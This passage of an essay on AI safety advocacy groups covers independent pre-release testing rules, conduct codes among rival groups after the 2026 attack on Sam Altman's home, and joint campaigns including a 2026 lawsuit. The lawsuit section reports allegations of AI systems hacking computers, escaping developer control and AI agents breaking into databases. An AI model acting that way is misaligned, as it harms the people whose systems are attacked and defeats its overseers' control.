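Nearly every AI safety group would support independent testing before release. The AI Safety Index divides the idea into two indicators: whether outsiders check the quality of a company's own safety tests, and whether unaffiliated experts get meaningful access to the model itself before the public does. A company that showed its test reports to a university the week before a launch might do well on the first and badly on the second.

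Two invented groups, one worried about superintelligence and the other about consumers, could sign the same demand and still want very different rules:

| Decision | Superintelligence group | Consumer group |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | The most powerful, before the company's own staff use them widely | Any model in a product for the public, however small |
| Which test? | Whether the model can help build weapons or escape control | Whether it encourages self-harm or gives dangerous advice |
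| Who pays? | A public body | The company |
| What result stops release? | Any success at a listed task | A rate of harmful answers above a set limit |
| Who reports a breach? | The tester, to a regulator | The tester, to the public |

The groups can settle the first two decisions by combining their proposals. The rule can list two kinds of model and a different test for each, though the company will object to the cost. The groups also have to define "release". The Index's reviewers want OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model inside the company before its staff use it widely, and a rule that covered only public launches would not require this. The rule must also define updates, or a company could test a weak version and improve it a week later without testing it again.

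Payment is a harder problem, because a tester that depends on a company's fees has a reason not to upset it. The Index's survey therefore includes questions about financial and governance ties, and about whether the evaluator relies on the company's business. Instead of paying testers directly, companies could pay into a fund that assigns testers without consulting the companies. The advocacy groups would need a similar rule for themselves. If one of them ran a testing business, the others would suspect that it had written the standard to bring itself customers, and a company might hire it hoping to soften its criticism.

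A rule that blocks a model's release based on test results needs to set both a numerical limit and the number of attempts testers make. Suppose a model must not succeed at a dangerous task in more than 5% of attempts, and its true success rate is 10%. If testers make 20 attempts, the model passes if it succeeds at most once, which will happen about 39% of the time if the attempts are independent. With 200 attempts, it passes only if it succeeds at most ten times, which will happen less than 1% of the time. Two companies could therefore meet the same 5% limit with very different levels of safety. The testers' skill also matters, because a model may fail with a clumsy instruction and succeed with a better one.

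The groups must then decide whether a company may release a model that fails testing. Some companies' promises to pause now depend on what competitors do. A policy group might accept this exception to keep a company in the negotiations, while PauseAI would probably say that it defeats the purpose. More meetings about wording won't resolve this disagreement, but the groups could still publish a common rule for testing and disclosure and campaign separately on what should happen when a model fails.

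A breach may also stay secret if the tester has signed a confidentiality agreement. The contract should let the tester publish a pass or fail result without the company's permission, and send dangerous details only to the authorities. Employees need protection too, because they may be the only people who know that a company used a model before testing it. Meta has a reasonable written whistleblowing policy, but the Index's reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops someone from criticising the company.

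With invented numbers, the part of the rule that covers the most powerful models might read:

> Before a company gives the public or more than 100 of its staff access to a listed model, a tester chosen by the common fund will make at least 200 attempts at each listed task. If the model succeeds in more than 5% of attempts at any task, the company will not extend access until the model passes a new test. The tester will publish the result within ten days.

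An outsider could tell whether a company had kept this promise. The groups would still need to decide who can add tasks to the list, since a model released next year may be able to do something nobody thought to test. They could give that job to a small technical panel, review the numbers every six months, and let any group publish a stricter version under its own name. Companies that met only the common rule could say so, but could not claim to have met the stricter one.

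## Agreeing on rules for the groups' own conduct

Groups that ask AI companies to accept outside tests and publish their failures can expect someone to ask which rules they accept themselves. They also have a more selfish reason to agree on rules, because if one group does something frightening, the public and officials may hold it against all the others.

### Judged by the worst-known member

After someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in April 2026, Goldman introduced readers to PauseAI and Stop AI as two groups with similar names. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US had flown to Washington for a lawful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, but when she landed, reporters wanted to ask her about the attack.

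Dean Ball, the policy analyst who had objected to the superintelligence statement, blamed the rhetoric of "the pause/stop crowd", according to The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech's figureheads*. His phrase lumps together two organisations that disagree about whether to break the law. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows both, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. These opinions don't show how much the attack changed the public's view of AI safety groups.

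Researchers have measured this kind of damage in the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the American chemical industry's trade association later wrote a code of conduct called Responsible Care. Michael Barnett and Andrew King found in 2008 that an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others, and that this effect weakened after the industry adopted the code. But King and Michael Lenox had found in 2000 that members of the scheme were improving their environmental performance more slowly than nonmembers. The code seems to have protected the industry's reputation for some years without making its members behave better.

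### Reputation as a club good

Donors and officials can rarely see how a non-profit is run. A common response is what Gugerty and Prakash, in *Voluntary Regulation of NGOs and Nonprofits*, call an accountability club, in which organisations volunteer to follow a set of rules. Members take on obligations about how they govern themselves and use their resources so that they can show outsiders they belong and set themselves apart from organisations that have not joined (Prakash and Gugerty 2010, *Trust but Verify?*).

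In economics, a club is a group that shares a benefit and can exclude outsiders from it. A good reputation is one such benefit, because another honest member doesn't use it up and an organisation that isn't on the membership list can't claim it.

A club can fail because too few organisations join. Members pay the costs at once, but the club's name is worth little until people have heard of it. A club can also fail because members break the rules unnoticed. When outsiders find out, the name loses its value even for members who followed the rules.

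A hypothetical example shows how the two failures are connected. Suppose a group gains 5 units from membership, in donations and access to officials, and gives up 3 by keeping the rules. An honest member gains 2. A cheat gains the full 5, unless the club catches and expels it, in which case it gains nothing. If the club catches 40% of cheats, a cheat gains 3 on average, more than an honest member. To make honesty the better choice, the club has to catch more than 60% of cheats. That threshold is what a member gives up by keeping the rules divided by the value of membership.

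Checking that thoroughly costs money. If each member pays 1.5 for the checks, an honest member still gains 0.5 by joining. If the checks cost 2.5, an honest member would lose by joining, and the club would have no members. Tremblay Boire, Gugerty and Prakash (2016), in *Regulation by Reputation*, describe the same tension in real clubs, where monitoring and sanctions reassure outsiders but make membership more expensive.

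Gugerty (2009) points out that strict standards, high fees and rigorous checks can also signal quality, because only good organisations may be able to meet them. Among AI groups, fees would be a poor signal because a flat fee would mostly show which groups were rich. ControlAI could pay it far more easily than PauseAI. Strict rules would work better. PauseAI already bans lawbreaking, so a shared ban would require no change from it, but Stop AI would have to give up its main tactic to join. Outsiders could then infer from the list of members which groups had ruled out lawbreaking, though the ban might not have changed any group's behaviour.

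### The 1994 code for disaster relief

The best-known code that rival charities have written for themselves is the *Code of Conduct for the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement and NGOs in Disaster Relief*. Eight large relief organisations, including Oxfam and Caritas, agreed on it in the summer of 1994. The number of agencies responding to disasters had been growing for years. Many were inexperienced, and they shared no professional standard. Drafting began before the Rwandan refugees reached Goma that July, but the scramble for contracts there showed why the agencies needed a code.

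The code has ten principles. Aid must go to people according to need, and agencies must not use it to promote a political or religious view. They should try not to serve as instruments of a government's foreign policy. They also promise to respect local culture, build on local people's abilities, involve the people they help in running programmes, and portray them in advertisements as dignified human beings. The agencies hold themselves accountable to the people they help and to their donors.

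Several of these principles are promises to try, which makes a breach hard to prove. The code also gave little guidance on the hardest question in Goma, whether to suspend aid while armed men controlled the camps. Its first principle puts the duty to relieve suffering above everything else, so a charity could have cited it as a reason to keep delivering food.

Nobody checked whether signatories complied. Organisations registered their support with the Red Cross federation, which kept the list, and the code was by its own terms voluntary and self-policing. In the example above, this would mean a chance of catching a cheat close to zero. But joining also required very little, and several hundred organisations joined.

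Later evaluations found the expected weaknesses. In 1996, an evaluation of the aid to Rwanda, sponsored by many governments and agencies, reported that some charities had worked so unprofessionally that they may have contributed to unnecessary deaths. Dorothea Hilhorst surveyed signatories for the code's tenth anniversary and found that they still valued it, but she thought more was needed to put it into practice (*Dead letter or living document?*, 2005). A coalition of agencies and donors evaluated the response to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami and found that international organisations had often pushed local ones aside, despite the code's principle about local abilities. The coalition recommended a certification system.

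None of these studies compared signatories with similar agencies that had not signed, so they can't show whether the code improved anyone's conduct. The code did give people a common list of principles to argue from. Evaluators of the British charities' response to the 2001 Gujarat earthquake, for example, went through the principles one by one. Relief agencies later wrote more precise rules. The Sphere standards, which they began drafting in 1997, include a minimum of 15 litres of water per person per day. Under a newer standard, from 2014, organisations can ask outside auditors to certify them, but far fewer have done so than signed the 1994 code.

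By 2010, non-profits had as many as 350 schemes for regulating one another, and researchers still knew little about whether they worked.

### From the lockdown at OpenAI to the attack on Altman's home

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices. Just before 11 a.m., someone had called the police about a man allegedly threatening to hurt people near the company's buildings. WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reported an internal message that linked the man to Stop AI. Goldman later identified him as Sam Kirchner, one of Stop AI's founders, and wrote that callers had told the police he was threatening to "murder people", but City Journal said it was unclear whether Kirchner was the man in the emergency call.

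Stop AI said that Kirchner had assaulted a member that week who refused to give him access to the group's money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. The member feared Kirchner might get a weapon. Transformer and City Journal both wrote that he had been trying to buy one, which goes further than Stop AI's statement. The group said it had expelled him and alerted the police and the security teams of the main AI companies. On the Friday morning, members found his home unlocked and empty.

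It is established that OpenAI went into lockdown and that Stop AI raised the alarm about its own founder. The assault and the threats are allegations, and no court could test them because Kirchner was still missing in April 2026. On the day of the lockdown, OpenAI's security team said it saw no sign of an active threat.

PauseAI US condemned the threat and confirmed that its 2024 protest with Kirchner took place before Stop AI existed, when he was using the name "No AGI". Its statement described unusually detailed rules. Volunteers sign an agreement to obey the law and remain nonviolent. Organisers inspect protest signs and reject any with blood on them or with figurative language that someone could take for a threat.

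Stop AI's statement ended with a message to Kirchner that included "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this was badly out of place on a day when hundreds of people feared an attack. The slogan also put a jab at PauseAI in a warning about somebody's safety.

Less than five months later, at about 3:30 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a petrol bomb set fire to a gate at Altman's home. Nobody was hurt. The authorities say the attacker went to OpenAI's headquarters within an hour and threatened to burn it down. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. The US Department of Justice (2026) charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm, a category that includes petrol bombs, and with attempting to destroy property with explosives. State prosecutors added charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, and Rodriguez reported in Newsday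 that he pleaded not guilty to both in May.

His intent is in dispute. Federal prosecutors say he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman, according to Courthouse News. The FBI alleges that he carried a document about killing Altman, with names and addresses, apparently of AI company heads, board members and investors (Duffy, 2026, *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*). His lawyer called the incident "a property crime, at best". She also said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*.

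His links with the campaign groups were slight. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) said that the group had warned him about an ambiguous message on its public server, and that he had never attended an event or held a role. PauseAI also admitted that a moderator began deleting his messages after the attack, as part of a routine ban, and stopped when the group realised that investigators might need them. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting after being told firmly that it would.

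These details helped correct the record. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) first called the suspect a likely follower of PauseAI, then added the group's denial. PauseAI was less careful when it described the attack as the act of "a lone individual". Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reported that, two months later, police were still looking for a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel and might have helped him. A group should say only what it knows about its own dealings with a suspect and leave the rest to investigators.

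The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) condemned the attack on the day it happened. Altman asked all sides to calm their rhetoric and tactics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home* (2026). PauseAI, Stop AI and the institute condemned the violence in separate but similar statements, but they do not appear to have published a joint pledge of nonviolence by early October 2026.

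In *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) found records of San Francisco police responding to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Do radical groups help or harm moderate ones?

Sociologists call the groups with the most far-reaching demands or most disruptive tactics a movement's radical flank. Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist, told Duffy that radical outbursts have sometimes made moderates more credible. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the effect can be positive or negative. She gave the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads in 2021. The public disliked the blockades, but her organisation credits them with drawing attention to home insulation, attention that more moderate groups then used to win policy changes.

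An example like this can't show what would have happened without the blockades. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two online experiments that tested the question, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group alongside another group in the same movement. The researchers kept the description of the moderate group the same and varied the other group's tactics and aims.

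Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence. Radical aims did not have this effect. According to the researchers, the other group's tactics made the moderates seem less radical by contrast, so participants identified more with the moderates.

It is less clear why radical demands do less than radical tactics to make moderates look reasonable. One possibility, which is only a guess, is that people attribute tactics to a particular group but suspect a whole movement of sharing the same final aim. Someone who learns that Stop AI wants a permanent ban might decide that PauseAI's pause is just the first step towards it, but would have no reason to expect ControlAI's lobbyists to chain doors shut.

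The experiments also left out most of the complications of a real protest. Participants learned about two clearly distinct groups, but members of the public may confuse PauseAI with Stop AI or have heard of only one.

In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek and colleagues studied an actual protest. They surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London for several days in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with the moderate organisation Friends of the Earth and to support it more. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to 53%.

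The rise is small, and the protest may not have caused all of it. A United Nations climate summit opened in Egypt the day before the disruption began, so anyone who started following climate news that week would have heard more about both groups. The survey also had no comparison group of people who missed the protests. Several of the researchers, including Rogers, worked for Social Change Lab, which studies how protest can succeed.

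Support for a moderate organisation is also different from support for its cause. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in earlier experiments (2020) that extreme protests reduced support for the movements that used them. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza (2019) studied real violence, using a survey that was under way when riots broke out in Barcelona. Support for 15-M, Spain's anti-austerity movement, fell by an average of 12 percentage points after the riots. Friends of the Earth might therefore gain a few supporters from a blockade while the wider movement lost many more from a riot.

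### What a disavowal should cover

A moderate group would be wrong to take these studies as permission to keep quiet about a rough ally, even if nobody's safety were at stake. The contrast can help moderates only if people know that the groups are separate, and they may not know this if the moderates say nothing. The evidence from Barcelona also suggests that real violence harms a movement more than any contrast is likely to help it.

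Groups should therefore condemn violence at once. They don't need to wait for a trial, because they can condemn an attack without deciding who carried it out. They should also publicly disclose any contact they had with the suspect, including the embarrassing parts, as PauseAI did.

Lawful but extreme aims are different. The experiments give PauseAI no reason to expect more support if it denounces Stop AI's call for a permanent ban as absurd, and it might need Stop AI's agreement on a treaty a month later. Peaceful lawbreaking falls between the two. After a blockade, PauseAI can say that it forbids blockades and took no part, but the research on Just Stop Oil gives it little reason to add that the participants are ruining the movement.

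The groups would also have to agree on what counts as violence. The essay *You can't trust violence*, by an advocate who phoned AI companies to warn them about Kirchner, argues that the word should include attacks on property because many people already use it that way, such attacks can escalate, and setting fire to a building risks hurting someone inside. The essay would leave out graffiti because it involves no force. The best argument against this definition is that English would then have no separate word for violence against people. PauseAI forbids attacks on property. Stop AI already counts them as violence, so it could probably sign a rule with this definition, but it would not sign a rule against all illegal protest.

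### Other rules that rivals could share

PauseAI might still refuse to sign a joint pledge with Stop AI, because the pledge would link their names. To avoid this, each group could adopt the same text separately and register it with an outside body.

| Rule | What would break it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No violence or threats | Harming or threatening people, or attacking property | Investigations and trials take months |
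| Pass on serious threats | Failing to warn the police and the other groups | Somebody may accuse an innocent person |
| Name large donors | Hiding anyone who gives over a tenth of the group's income | Some donors could lose their jobs |
| Correct false claims | Leaving a known factual error in place for a week | Predictions can't be checked yet |
| Treat allies decently | Personal insults, or disrupting another group's event | Groups disagree about who is an ally |

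The second rule might have mattered most in 2026. Moreno-Gama received a warning on PauseAI's server and separately asked Stop AI whether he could talk about violence. Either exchange could look trivial alone, but someone who knew about both might have been more worried. Still, two such messages probably wouldn't have led anyone to predict the attack, and if moderators reported every angry post, the police would soon stop listening. The rule would need a high threshold and one trained person in each group to apply it.

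Rules about funding would help groups with unnamed donors, such as Pull the Plug and Irreplaceable, answer accusations that somebody else controls them. PauseAI's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, according to Goldman, and readers can judge whether that matters. A donor who works for an AI company may have good reasons to stay anonymous. In that case, the group could give the donor's name to an independent accountant, who would publish what share of its income the donor provided and whether the money came from an AI company.

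A rule on false claims has to be limited to matters of fact. Critics such as Ball and Weiss-Blatt want the groups to tone down their warnings about extinction, but many groups exist to give that warning and won't sign a rule against it. The groups could agree to correct wrong poll figures or crowd counts. They could also ban language that wishes harm on named people, much as PauseAI US already bans signs that someone could read as threats.

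A rule about allies should not forbid criticism either. ControlAI's explanation of its strategy includes more than 500 words of criticism of Coefficient Giving, and the field would be worse off if nobody dared to criticise the field's main funder. The rule could ban insults and require groups to send serious criticism to its target two days before publication. The groups would still have to decide whom the rule protects. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* points out that the group's chief executive and many of its staff and volunteers used to work in the AI industry, and that many people in the industry feel trapped in a race. PauseAI might extend the rule to AI company employees, but Pull the Plug, whose members interrupt executives' dinners, probably would not.

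### Who could enforce them

Funders have the most power to enforce such rules, since they could give grants only to groups that follow them. But a funder that also runs its own campaigns, as the Future of Life Institute does, would be judging its competitors. It would also have no power over a group that took none of its money. The groups could judge one another instead, but they would be tempted to punish rivals over old quarrels or agree to go easy on each other.

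A small outside panel would be better, perhaps made up of a retired judge, a journalist and someone who has run a protest movement. Member groups could pay for it in proportion to their income. The panel would hear complaints, give the accused group a chance to reply, and publish what it found and what remained unproven. In an emergency it could suspend a group within a day and decide later whether to expel it.

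Shared rules would also make it harder for someone with a bad reputation to move from one group to another unnoticed. Transformer reported that in 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired the podcaster John Sherman and soon parted with him after learning that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the danger. He later started his own organisation. A panel could have asked him to disown the remark before letting the new organisation register, though it could not have stopped him from starting it.

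The panel's strongest penalty would be to take a group off the list and explain why. Stop AI may not care, because it does not depend on legislators or large foundations. Removal would matter more to a policy group, provided officials and donors checked the list before agreeing to a meeting or a grant.

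## Running a joint campaign and keeping it together

A joint campaign may need staff and money for months, whereas a group can sign a text, adopt a standard and stay on a register of well-behaved organisations without spending much. Partners learn what each will actually contribute only after the campaign has begun. AI groups have run joint campaigns for a bill in California, a march in London and a lawsuit in San Francisco, which required very different levels of commitment from their members.

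### Three sponsors for one bill

In California, an outside organisation can sponsor a bill by helping a legislator draft it, recruiting supporters and sending witnesses to hearings, but only the legislator can introduce it. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the organisation behind the extinction statement; Encode, then a youth group called Encode Justice; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on incomes and corporate power.

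The final bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and bring in outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued a company whose violation caused serious harm.

Wiener led the negotiations, and the sponsors offered him different strengths. The Center for AI Safety could explain the technical risks, Encode could speak for young people, and Economic Security California Action already knew how to lobby in Sacramento. The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, which gave a group worried about corporate power its own reason to support the bill. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who worked on the bill for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, later joined Encode.

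The sponsors do not appear to have published how they split the costs. California requires organisations that employ lobbyists to report their spending every quarter, but not how much they spent on each bill. Coefficient Giving had given the Center for AI Safety millions of dollars, so opponents could describe the bill as a rich donor's project. They also pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models and might have gained customers from the bill. He gave up his stake in July 2024, after the accusation had circulated for weeks. The other sponsors had no part in the company but still had to defend the bill.

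In August, Wiener accepted amendments, including several that Anthropic had requested. They removed a proposed state agency and criminal penalties for lying to it, and they limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker. All three sponsors continued to support the weakened bill. Partners in a similar position may have only a few days to decide, so they need to know beforehand which cuts each of them could accept.

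Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. He also asked a group of experts to advise on what the state should do instead.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require outside audits. Encode and Economic Security's California arm sponsored this bill too, with the Secure AI Project replacing the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

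The campaign looked like a total defeat in October 2024, but by late 2025 it looked like a first step towards a partial success. The experts' report and another year of AI progress also helped to change the governor's position. Leicht argues that the defeat hurt most safety organisations, but two of the sponsors evidently still worked with each other and with Wiener on the next bill.

### The march in London

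The London march of 28 February 2026 was a much smaller undertaking. PauseAI's British branch and Pull the Plug led it together, with a shared route and date, but made separate demands. Neither appears to have published what the march cost or who paid. Volunteer-run marches are usually cheap, so the missing information mattered less than it would in a campaign with salaries.

The organisers could leave their disagreement about policy unresolved because the march lasted only one afternoon. The turnout was good by the movement's standards, but the march does not appear to have changed any policy of the government or of the three companies whose offices it passed. PauseAI's jumps in sign-ups came months later, after alarming news from the AI companies.

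Research on turnout offers some guidance on dividing the work. In *Coalition Form and Mobilization Effectiveness in Local Social Movements*, Andrew Jones and colleagues (2001) compared 14 protest events and found that the most effective at drawing people had one organisation leading the planning while others mobilised their own members. A plausible reason is that one group can decide quickly, and people are more likely to come when a group they already belong to asks them.

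The study covered only fourteen events, and the organisations that led alone may already have had the best contacts. It also measured turnout, not whether anyone in power took notice. Still, its advice is easy to follow. For their next march, PauseAI and Pull the Plug could have one group book the stewards and agree the route with the police while the other recruits marchers. They might then swap roles next time, so that neither always appears to be the junior partner.

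The organisers could also check whether marching together raised turnout. Volunteers could ask every tenth marcher which group had told them about the event and whether they would have come to a march by that group alone, which would give a rough answer by evening. A joint march that drew 300 people added little to turnout if two separate marches would have drawn 150 each, though a single larger crowd may still get more press coverage.

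### A lawsuit with four plaintiffs

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The Alliance for Secure AI warns about the risks of advanced AI, Public Citizen is a long-established consumer organisation, and the Heat Initiative works on child safety online. The fourth plaintiff, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, belongs to the campaign that organised college walkouts that autumn. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint for all four.

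The nonprofits make one claim, under California's unfair competition law. According to Nagle's *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*, they argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, and they want an immediate order barring each company from building or deploying any system more capable than its current best. They also want to stop AI systems from directing AI research on their own. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful in their complaint, including releasing systems that hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control.

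The demand is far more definite than most joint texts on AI, but a judge would still have to decide what "more capable" means. A new model might be better at mathematics but no better at writing software. A company could also argue that a cheaper version of an existing model is not more capable, even if the company can run a thousand copies of it for the same price.

No plaintiff has said publicly that it leads the group, and the order of the names doesn't show which one does, because it varies by source. The joint announcement puts Irreplaceable first, Nagle starts with Public Citizen, and CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* describes a suit by the Alliance for Secure AI "alongside" the other three. The lack of a declared leader may not matter while Platkin is writing the briefs, but it will if a company offers to settle, because a lawyer with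 several clients can't accept a joint settlement unless each of them consents.

The four groups divided the public argument in their announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. Phil Aroneanu of Irreplaceable talked about jobs, schools and energy bills, and wanted a freeze until Americans have "a say and a stake" in AI's future. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen wanted the court to apply existing law to reckless corporations. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said companies were handing AI research over to AI itself. Each group could address its own supporters without asking the others to adopt its reasons.

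Brooke Istook of the Heat Initiative had to explain why a child-safety organisation was suing over systems that do not exist yet. She said the protections her group had won would be worth little if companies lost control of what they built. If she holds to that, a company could not get the Heat Initiative to drop out of the case by offering better parental controls. The four would be wise to put this in writing before anyone makes such an offer.

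### Who pays, and who has to prove it

The plaintiffs have not said who is paying for the case. They want a court order, not damages, so a victory would bring no payout to share. California courts can, however, make the losing side pay the legal fees of people who sue in the public interest. If the case fails, the plaintiffs could easily quarrel over who covers the costs.

Private plaintiffs can sue under the unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. In the California Medical Association's case against the insurer Aetna, the California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter a threat to its mission. Time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count. The four plaintiffs say they had to take resources away from other planned work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups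 sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

Each group may therefore have to show what it had planned and what it did instead. Public Citizen can point to decades of other work. Irreplaceable may find this harder, because it launched only eleven weeks before the suit and was set up to campaign on AI. Good timesheets would help the coalition with this and with any later argument about who did most of the work.

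The companies will probably ask about donors. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and other small groups that had criticised its plan to become a more conventional business. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that OpenAI's lawyer wanted to know whether the groups' backers owned shares in OpenAI's competitors. The company suspected that one group was connected to Elon Musk because its chair lived in a house owned by a firm called Tesla Place, which the firm's owners had named after the street.

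That suspicion was silly, but answering a subpoena still takes a small organisation's time and money. Irreplaceable does not name its donors. Protos reports that the founder of an AI safety fellowship said the campaign originated with the Center for AI Safety, which would tie the lawsuit to the sponsors of SB 1047. That would not be improper, but Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative would be in an awkward position if they learned from an OpenAI court filing who funded their partner. Partners in a lawsuit should tell one another about their large donors before they file, even if they tell nobody else.

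### A freeze that nobody has ordered

No court had ruled by 13 November 2026, and Bot Mutiny found that no defendant had filed a response. Meta declined to comment. The case is difficult because a judge would have to stop the main work of five large companies largely on the basis of harm that has not happened yet. The plaintiffs answer that AI agents have already broken into companies and government databases, but these allegations have not been proven in court.

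States are suing too, which will make it hard to say what any one lawsuit achieved. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June and asked a judge in September to stop it from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October. After Florida's request, OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models. Florida could claim credit for the pause, but OpenAI was also dealing with a series of incidents involving its own agents and might have paused anyway.

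A separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. That gives the four non-profits a reason to prefer a court order to a private settlement in which rival companies promise to stop together.

The lawsuit is also ahead of Irreplaceable's own timetable. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets aside 2026 for recruiting supporters and 2027 for bringing labour, consumer, child-safety and climate organisations together around a shared federal agenda. Organisations of two of those kinds joined Irreplaceable in court before 2027. Suing together may have built some of the trust the agenda will need, but the four groups have so far agreed only on what companies should stop doing. The plan also promises binding federal regulation by 1 January 2030, so anyone can judge by that date whether it has succeeded.

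### Do coalitions win more often?

Researchers have compared many more campaigns than these, mostly in lobbying. In *Lobbying Coalitions and Government Policy Change*, David Nelson and Susan Webb Yackee (2012) studied how American federal agencies write regulations. An agency publishes a draft, anyone may comment, and the agency then issues a final version. They surveyed more than 400 organisations that had lobbied over these rules and analysed how the texts changed. Coalitions had more influence when they were larger and when their members agreed on what they wanted.

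The two findings are hard to act on together, because the more organisations join, the harder it is for them all to give the same message. If twelve organisations write to an agency official asking for the same definition of a "release", the official has wording to use in the final rule, but if each asks for a different definition, they may only persuade the official that the subject needs further study.

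In *When Diversity Works* (2019), Wiebke Marie Junk studied lobbying on 50 policy issues in five western European countries to see whether coalitions benefit from having different kinds of members, such as businesses and charities. Diverse coalitions did better on issues that attracted a lot of attention, but diversity didn't help on obscure issues and could even be a handicap. When many organisations are competing to be heard, an unusual alliance shows politicians that support is broad. Coalitions need that signal less on a quiet technical question, and their members still have to spend time reconciling their views.

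If this holds for AI, a consumer organisation, a child-safety group and two AI campaigns are a sensible mix for a lawsuit on a subject that was in the news every day. The same four might be poorly suited to an obscure consultation on how testers should report their results. A few specialists who already agreed could probably respond faster and better.

Neither study can show whether working together caused the success, because groups choose when to form a coalition. They may do so when they already expect to win and want a share of the victory, or because they are desperate, as Hanegraaff and Pritoni's survey of frightened organisations suggests. To see how much this could matter, suppose there are 50 easy campaigns, which succeed 60% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which succeed 20% of the time, and that working together changes neither rate.

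| Where groups form coalitions | Campaigns won by coalitions | Campaigns won by single groups |
|---|---|---|
| 40 easy campaigns and 10 hard ones | 26 of 50 | 14 of 50 |
| 10 easy campaigns and 40 hard ones | 14 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

Coalitions have no effect in either row, but they seem nearly twice as successful as single groups in the first and seem to do serious damage in the second. The comparison can also hide a real benefit. If coalitions added 10 percentage points to the chance of winning each campaign they joined, those in the second row would win 19 of 50, still well below the 26 that single groups won.

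This may partly explain why most lobbying studies find that coalitions have no effect or a negative one. Researchers can try to compare campaigns of similar difficulty, but difficulty is hard to measure afterwards, when everyone knows who won. Groups could make the comparison easier by writing down how likely they think success is before they decide whether to join forces.

Better still, a coalition with many similar targets could choose at random which ones to approach jointly. If it planned to approach 40 city councils about the same rule, it could draw lots to pick 20 for a joint approach and let its members contact the other 20 separately. The result would be weak evidence about Congress or a court, and 40 councils might be too few to detect a modest effect, but it would still be better evidence than most advocacy groups have about any of their work.

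### Why coalitions end

The American movement against the Iraq war shows how quickly a large coalition can lose its members before achieving its goal. In *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention*, Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas (2011) surveyed 5,398 demonstrators between 2007 and 2009 and interviewed 40 of the movement's leaders. Over those years, the largest protests shrank from hundreds of thousands of people to a few hundred, even though the war in Iraq continued and President Obama sent more troops to Afghanistan.

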